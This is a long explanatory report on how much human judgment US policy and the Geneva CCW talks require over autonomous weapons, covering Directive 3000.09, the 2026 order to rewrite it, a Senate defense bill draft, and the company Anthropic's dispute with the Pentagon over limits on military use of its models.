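# Cheaper Human Oversight and the Duty to Keep Human Control over Weapons

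## What does human oversight of weapons cost, and why do militaries want it cheaper?

Human oversight of weapons is the work people do to decide on an attack, watch it unfold and stop it if something goes wrong. Armed forces have passed parts of that work to machines for decades, and some drones and missiles now need a person for only a few moments, or only before launch. Engineers see each human intervention (any act by which a person approves, corrects, redirects or stops a system while it is running) as a drawback because it takes attention that the operator could give to another machine. Policymakers treat human judgment as a duty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, over how much control people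 must keep. A lawyer may see a design change that an engineer would call efficient as a commander giving away a decision that only a person may make.

Suppose an operator supervises several armed drones as they search for enemy vehicles over farmland crossed by a few roads. A commander has set the boundaries of the search area, the hours of the search and the types of vehicle to look for. The drones fly their own search patterns. When a drone's software matches a shape in the camera picture to a listed type, the operator's screen shows the picture, the position and the software's confidence score for the match. Farmers drive trucks on the same roads, the enemy has requisitioned some trucks of the same make, and the radio link sometimes drops out. How much of the operator's work could the software take over, and which parts should stay with a person?

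### From finding a target to striking it

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's joint doctrine on targeting, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a sensor detects a possible target. In the fix step, other sensors turn to the same spot to confirm what the object is and determine its exact position. Forces then track its movements and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. Most of the judgment falls in the target step, where staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of things that forces may not strike. They also estimate the damage to anything nearby, choose a weapon and obtain a decision to attack. In the engage step, forces pass on the order and carry it out while still checking the target's identity. Finally, they assess whether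 the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons, such as an armed drone, can do nearly all of this alone, with what *JP 3-60* calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Defense Department approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the service has revised its own targeting doctrine to match and added requirements on reducing harm to civilians.

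A person can act at several points along the chain. The operator with the drones can select a target by pointing to a vehicle on the screen, or approve one that the software has proposed. With a veto, the drone attacks unless the operator objects in time. The difference between approval and veto matters most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with another drone, or the link has failed, a drone that needs approval will leave the truck alone, but one that is subject only to a veto will destroy it. The operator may also be able to stop an attack already under way, if the link works and a few seconds remain.

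Finally, the commander can set limits beforehand on target types and on how long and over what distance the weapon operates. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these limits from real-time controls such as a kill switch. It also points out that a decision to use force can originate long before the strike, when planners set goals and draw up target lists. Deciding early did not begin with AI; *JP 3-60* already recommends "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance" for fleeting targets.

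People usually sort these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", which DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes as generally representing a decision-making process. With a human in the loop, a person must select or approve the target before any attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, and nobody can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

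The labels describe how people run a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. The firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop. Researchers on human performance use "out of the loop" differently, to describe supervisors who have so little to do that they become spectators and can no longer correct a failure. This can happen even to an operator whom the rules class as on the loop.

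### What oversight uses up

Human oversight most obviously takes up the operator's attention. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews research on people who supervise groups of robots. These supervisors need situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what is out there, what it means and what will probably happen next. After an alert interrupts them, people can take a long time to recover their awareness of the main task, and constant switching between tasks is associated with slower responses and more errors. So when a drone flags a truck, the operator spends time on that picture and may also lose track of what the other drones are doing. But reducing the workload helps only up to a point, since the review also reports that performance falls when people have too little to do.

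Oversight also takes time, and the situation can change while the operator looks. A vehicle that was in the open when the drone found it may reach a village or a wood before approval comes. The checks that *JP 3-60* puts into the "target" step take even longer, and they require people to estimate damage, check restrictions and clear the airspace, as well as people with the authority to approve. A search that runs day and night needs all of them in shifts.

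Human oversight also requires training. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "readily understandable to trained operators" and indicate which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. That wording presupposes operators who have already learned what the system does well and where it fails, and they need retraining whenever the software changes.

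Much of the radio link's load is there for people, who need pictures where a machine can work from coordinates. *The AI-enhanced kill chain*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, relays an account in *The Economist* of Scarlet Dragon, a US exercise in which forces searched a large area for a small target. Instead of high-definition pictures for people to look at, satellites sent compact estimates of the target's location that another sensor or a targeting system could read. This made the search much faster, but Project Ploughshares saw it as a further move away from meaningful human control. The two descriptions can both be right, because the compact messages save bandwidth by leaving out the pictures a person would have checked.

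### Why militaries want to spend less of it

Jamming is the most immediate reason militaries want human oversight to be less of a burden. A drone that must wait for approval is useless once the enemy has cut its link, and both sides in Ukraine have built drones that can carry on without one. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds something to strike. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming denies radio control, and it can reportedly use AI to select and engage targets with no operator involved. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could also adjust their flight after losing the signal, but operators had picked the final target groups on their screens, so the software was there to finish an attack that a person had begun.

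Some attacks come too fast for a person to assess each one. The Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, entered service in 1980. According to Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), during an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input. Few people object to such defences. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that people supervise them and can cancel or suspend an attack, and that forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent. The argument from reaction time is sound for a missile seconds from the ship, but much weaker for a truck on a farm road, because the operator usually has time to take a second look.

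Commanders also argue more broadly that in a war between large armies, each side would have to strike great numbers of targets faster than the other. In this case speed is an advantage, and militaries can choose how much human checking to give up for it. Legal experts told CNN that the pace at which AI helps commanders reach lethal decisions raises new questions about when and how often a human needs to take part.

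Finally, drones are cheap and numerous. When the drone is cheap, the trained person at the screen becomes the expensive part, and the obvious way to save money is to have each person oversee more drones (researchers call the number of drones per operator fan-out). Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, which adds that the small-drone war in Ukraine has increased the pressure on the US military to keep up. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for a command devoted to such machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an internal memo of November 30 that gives the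 command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". The memo also set December 4 as the date for directing the services on new career fields in robotics, which suggests that the Pentagon does not think it has the people it needs yet, though public figures on the shortage of operators are hard to find.

### The duties that stay with people

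International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, gives attackers three duties. The first, distinction, requires them to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A requisitioned truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but normally stops being one when it returns to hauling grain.

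Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether an attack on the truck is proportionate depends on who is near it at that moment and how much military advantage destroying it would bring that day, and both can change within minutes.

Under the principle of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose means that limit the harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected.

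The ICRC holds that people must make these assessments and remain accountable for them, although machines may carry out technical tasks. Military policies take a similar position in looser terms. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The harder question is when people must exercise their judgment. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that weapons may lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, likewise argued that human control works best across the whole targeting process. The ICRC accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon can only judge beforehand.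 It says the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, which is possible only under strict limits. Oversight that takes little effort during the flight may therefore require a great deal of work beforehand.

### Flying the drone and choosing the target

An operator who steers by hand has little attention left for the pictures. It is hard to object to handing the steering to software, which often works better. Hussein and Abbass cite a study of simulated foraging missions in which even simple robot swarms running by themselves outperformed swarms whose low-level actions a person controlled, though people were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, which ICRC (2016) calls a weapon's critical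 functions. A weapon does not meet this definition merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined.

Saving labour on the decision to use force is different because it leaves the operator less to judge with. A designer can do it by shortening the operator's look at each truck, letting one approval cover several vehicles, or replacing approval with a veto. After each change, the system's description still includes a human. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

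The line between helping an operator search for targets and helping to choose them is not always clear. Software that sorts camera pictures helps with searching, but it also influences the choice of target because it determines which vehicles the operator sees and in what order. An autopilot frees up some of the operator's time, and the commander decides whether that time goes to a closer look at each truck or to supervising more drones.

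Some critics would deliberately make the decision to strike take more time and effort. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a business technology blog, summarises proposals by Eli Talbert to keep the irreversible parts of the kill chain slow. The analyst who finds a target and the commander who authorises the strike would be different people. The analyst would have to record a first judgment before seeing the software's confidence score, and someone would have to write a sentence giving the reason.

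## What does US policy require of human judgment?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the current version of Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets no minimum time for studying a target and no maximum number of weapons per operator.

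US policy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Under a separate paragraph, those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Because the design requirement mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come from an officer who never sees the target. The requirement also concerns the use of force in general, so a commander's single decision to send a weapon into an area for an hour might cover every strike it makes there. The glossary does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment".

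### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon itself may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. Missiles that lock on to a target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, although nobody is watching when the seeker switches on. The Department of Defense relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. A missile can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if there is some chance that it will hit something nobody chose.

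Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The directive does not require this supervision for every autonomous weapon, but it applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to any weapon that uses AI. Those principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

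The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft is such a group, but a model of tank or a listed type of truck is not. If an operator marks a column of tanks on the screen and lets a missile pick one of them, the missile is semi-autonomous. If another operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model it can find, that weapon is autonomous. Both operators made one decision and pressed one button, so their oversight took about the same effort. But the first knew which objects were at risk and where they were, while the second knew only a description that objects might match later.

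Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on what it "is intended" to engage, but the same airframe and software might work as either an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense partly addresses this problem by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding who must approve it.

### Keeping to the commander's limits

An autonomous weapon can attack without further human approval, so the limits people set beforehand matter a great deal. The directive requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

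Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for an hour, and it begins to pursue a vehicle that then drives out of the valley. The weapon may request the operator's approval to continue if it has a working radio link, but otherwise it must break off. This is the closest the directive comes to a general rule that a machine must get a person's input, and the rule is triggered when the weapon would go outside the commander's limits. Doubt about whether the vehicle is military does not trigger it unless the commander has made some level of certainty one of those limits.

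Losing the radio link does not trigger it either, provided that the weapon stays within its limits. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, such a weapon could not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence, and this omission is probably the most important change in the rewrite for anyone interested in unattended weapons. The drafters may have thought the sentence unnecessary, because a weapon that picks new targets after losing its link meets the definition of an autonomous weapon and would normally need approval as one. Still, the 2012 text prohibited this behavior outright, whereas it now depends on which approvals the weapon has. The current text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and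 requires designers to minimize the consequences of failures, but it prescribes no particular response to a lost link.

The rules on controls and training are meant to inform the operator's judgment. The controls must be understandable, give feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders know the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. These rules would let a service object to a badly designed screen or an untrained crew. They give much weaker grounds for objecting that a well-trained operator with a good screen has forty weapons to watch, because the directive does not require reviewers to check workload.

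Testing must also be realistic. Testers must try the weapon against adversaries who adapt and must look for unanticipated behavior. When engineers later change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data. These tests aim to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as people expect. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean removing the risk by never firing. That is a reasonable definition for a weapon, but it leaves officials to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

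### Senior review

Senior Pentagon officials must approve autonomous weapons that fall outside four exemptions. A military service that proposes to develop or field a weapon first works out whether an exemption applies. If one does, the service is supposed to document that finding and follow the normal rules for buying weapons. A working group of officials from across the department can advise when the answer is unclear.

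Unless a weapon is exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For a large program, formal development starts at an acquisition decision called Milestone B. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation stage. Much research can therefore take place before anyone at this level reviews the weapon.

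The officials check that the design allows appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", that the weapon will stay within its limits of time and area, and that the design and the plans for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look at safeguards against failure and tampering, plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Because the first check covers planning, the officials can count judgment that a commander exercises before launch, possibly before any particular target has been identified.

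A weapon needs a second approval before fielding, which the directive defines as putting it into operational use. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the official for research, and the three officials review results instead of plans. The service must have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls, its doctrine and its training together allow appropriate judgment. The service must also have a way to detect when the weapon's surroundings, incoming data or use change enough to cause failures. It must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and lawyers must have completed a full legal review.

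Approval does not carry over to a version with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The word "substantially" matters a great deal for weapons that use machine learning, because engineers may retrain a target recognizer every few weeks and the Department of Defense gives no measure of how much a retrained model may differ before the officials must review it again.

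The following weapons are exempt from senior review:

| Weapon | What it may attack | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No limit in the exemption | Selects the individual target or specific target group |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending a base with personnel, or a platform with people aboard | Materiel, during time-critical or saturation attacks | Can step in and end the engagement |
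| Operator-supervised weapon defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Materiel | Can step in and end the engagement |
| Autonomous weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming | Materiel | Need not supervise |

"Materiel" means military equipment and supplies, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets always requires senior review, however closely an operator supervises it. The exemptions for defensive weapons follow the argument from reaction time, which applies to a ship's last defence against missiles. The argument fits the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles less well, because there the directive does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. As forces deploy more drones and robot boats, the range of weapons that might qualify for this exemption will grow. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt defensive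 weapon for any other purpose.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any official who takes part in it. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The duty to design for human judgment, the testing rules and a separate requirement for legal review still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

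Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The public therefore has no list of approved and rejected weapons that would show what officials have accepted as appropriate judgment.

### Is a human always in the loop?

None of these rules requires a person to approve each strike. For an autonomous weapon, senior officials approve the type of weapon, a commander decides to use it, and someone activates it. After that, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, which is what the directive means by "autonomous".

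In June 2026 a Pentagon official described the policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official said that the department's policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09 for the view that an operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. "In the loop" usually means that a person selects or approves the target before the attack, and the directive doesn't require that. The statement is easier to defend if the "critical operational decision" is the decision to launch, which somebody always makes. But this reading would put a human in the loop of practically any weapon, including one that nobody could recall after launch.

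The official may have been describing what American forces do, which can be stricter than the policy requires. A commander can require approval of each strike even where the directive does not. This practice is worth having, but a commander under pressure can drop it without breaking the directive if the weapon is approved for autonomous use.

The official also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use, which agrees with the directive. This establishes who is accountable for a strike, but not whether that person had the time or information to prevent a bad one.

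The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion would probably cover software that recommends targets to staff officers, who then send an aircraft, even though such software may influence more strikes than any autonomous drone. For this software, the assurance that a human is in the loop has to come from targeting doctrine and the law of war.

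### Who decides what is appropriate?

The United States gave its fullest public explanation of "appropriate" in a working paper on human-machine interaction that it submitted to the Geneva talks in August 2018. The United States argued there that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, surroundings and even the functions of a single weapon. It also argued that machines should help carry out what commanders and operators intend, and that a computer will sometimes do a task better than a person.

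In the same paper, the American delegation wrote that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, if the operator only presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommends. The delegation used this example to argue that judgment is a better standard than control. The argument has two implications, both consistent with the directive's wording. First, adding an approval button does not satisfy the directive by itself, and a design that leaves the operator two seconds for each approval might fail. Second, a thoughtful decision before launch could involve more judgment than a hundred rushed approvals in flight.

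Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control, has criticized the directive since its first version. It mainly objects that a department's internal policy cannot substitute for a law. The directive binds only the Pentagon, senior officials can approve the weapons that worry campaigners or waive the review, and a later administration can rewrite the text. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, judged that the 2023 version seemed designed to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal.

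Defenders of the rewrite did not really dispute Klare's description. They told Breaking Defense that the new text helped weapons developers by clarifying the process, adding a flowchart and a working group, and that it imposed no major new limits. They saw this as a strength because developers who do not understand the rules may avoid useful projects or skip checks. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the update, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology and that the military will want reliable weapons in any case.

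A good argument for the flexible standard is that a rule requiring the same human check for a ship's gun facing a missile and a drone hunting trucks would be useless for one of them. But the standard's defenders have not offered any way to tell when the Pentagon has chosen the wrong level of human judgment. A flexible standard could come with published examples or reasons for past decisions, as legal standards such as "reasonable care" do, but the secrecy of the reviews prevents that.

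### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

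The memorandum defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". That would be an undemanding test of control over a weapon. An officer could meet it by watching a recording of the previous day's strikes and having engineers correct the software. Correcting software afterwards might be enough for an office assistant, but it would be too late for people in a truck that a drone had mistaken for a military one. The definition doesn't prevent the Pentagon from requiring more, and the existing duty to design for human judgment does require more. But the memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only once, when Trump accuses America's competitors of having little regard for it.

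Some people with experience of the policy were not alarmed by the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center, told Breaking Defense that it was not a dramatic break and emphasized the right things about testing and controllability. Horowitz also saw more continuity than change and said the department had already announced an update of the directive. Both men were assessing the memorandum, which leaves the detailed rules on weapons to the new directive. In July, Just Security argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

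Others worried about the speed. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on American troops. Gallego also asked:

- whether adversaries might provoke accidents to turn allies against American bases, and whether the Pentagon had assessed this;
- how the department was balancing quick adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation;
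- what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host American forces;
- whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory;
- who was working on civilian harm, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff for it.

Gallego wanted answers by June 26. The letter mentions the risk that a revision could limit human judgment, but none of its six questions is about what level of judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate. Most are about the consequences of failure, which a defense secretary may find harder to answer vaguely.

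By December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, no new directive had become public. The milestones Vincent reported from the November 30 memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command include nominating a commander by January 7 and reaching a first level of readiness by October 1, 2027, but not issuing a new directive. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text still applies. Some rules may exist in a classified version, since the memorandum also called for a secret annex on sensitive matters.

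Once a new text exists, annual reviews will let officials update it, but will also give them a regular opportunity to lower the standard. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that AI moves so fast that a policy can be out of date within six months, which is an argument for regular revision.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's

While the government was planning these changes, one of its suppliers, Anthropic, tried to hold it to a stricter rule. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without any person involved, but accepted that such weapons might one day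 be important for defence. The administration then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits.

The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a company should not have a veto over military operations. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But if a human were always in the loop, as the department maintained, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have restricted the military very little. The limit mattered because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without further human input, and Anthropic's terms would have barred the use of its models in them.

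The White House's June memorandum made a similar dispute less likely to end in a supplier's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company-controlled remote off switch would clearly break the first requirement. It is less clear how that requirement would apply to a model whose training leads it to refuse certain targeting tasks.

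### The Senate's version

Congress could put the human-judgment standard into law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved toward this on June 10, when it finished its draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also write the directive's review process into law and prohibit the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

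The draft is more specific than the directive about what a weapon must include. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end an attack, and a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The weapon must also give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it uses to select targets. Under the directive, only operator-supervised weapons must let an operator end an engagement in progress. The Senate's list appears to require something similar of every weapon the bill covers, which could be a problem for a drone that has to finish its mission under jamming. That would depend largely on whether these features must work throughout the flight or only be present on the drone.

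The records may be the most useful part, because after a mistaken strike investigators could see what the software had detected and what it had shown the operator. The committee also wants the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could show whether operators notice errors in time. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, reports that testing and human-oversight rules would apply before prototyping, earlier than the directive's senior review. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the funding for the testing office that would have to check whether the weapons work as expected.

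NOTUS pointed out that the bill does not describe what the required human judgment would look like. That criticism holds even with the longer list of features, because a drone could have a monitoring screen, a stop button and excellent records while its operator was overseeing too many other drones to use these features.

The House Armed Services Committee's own draft included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. On December 9, 2026, Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* reported that congressional negotiators were still expected to remove disputed provisions on other subjects before publishing a final bill. The Senate's human-judgment provisions had not become law by then.

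## What have states agreed in Geneva about human control?

The Pentagon's directive applies only to American forces. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members include the United States, Russia and China. In September 2026 a group of government experts there agreed on a set of measures for these weapons, including limits on their targets, duration and area of operation. In November the treaty's members agreed to draft an "instrument" from that work by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. None of the agreed measures limits how many weapons one operator may supervise or guarantees the operator a minimum time to judge a target.

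### How one state can block a decision

The CCW, a 1980 convention, sets general terms, and its separate protocols contain the rules for particular kinds of weapon. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols so far, including ones on blinding lasers and the explosives left behind after a war. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, but only 111 had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on official conference documents.

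Members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A single government can keep objecting until the sponsors weaken the text enough for it to accept or time runs out, and the sponsors usually prefer a weak decision to none. Objections can also hold up procedure. At the November conference, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the meeting ended five days later without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

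The result has been very different in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the Assembly can't require the CCW's members to negotiate.

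### From guiding principles to a draft text

States held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that forces should operate them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

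Under the principle most relevant to an operator's work, "human-machine interaction" could take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent would depend on the circumstances and the weapon. Both an engineer's choice of training data and an operator's last look at a truck could therefore count as interaction. The principles included no test for whether there was too little interaction during an attack.

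The group's instructions became slightly more ambitious. In December 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. Diplomats use "instrument" for almost any agreed document, including treaties and voluntary codes.

From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. By September 2025 Brazil was speaking for 42 countries that considered the text a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

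The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the targets. The central sentence calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. Under the draft, states should ensure this by, among other things:

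- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics;
- limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use;
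- making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

Other parts of the draft called for realistic testing, training, understandable controls and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The draft "prohibited" attacks on civilians, which the law of war already forbids, but used only "should" for most of the measures that would change how armed forces use these weapons.

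### What survived in September 2026

The draft report that the chair circulated in July, before the final session, had already dropped the limit on types of military target. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft but regretted that omission. It urged states to keep the paragraph on human judgment and control at its current level of detail. It also supported keeping a newer requirement that the functions by which a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets be adequately predictable and reliable.

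On September 3, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a shorter version, according to the machine-made transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law of war. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland called what remained a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against further cuts. In the same meeting, the American delegate praised the text's overall balance and described the remaining work on its legal wording as "a technical exercise". Russia also welcomed the draft and asked for fine-tuning.

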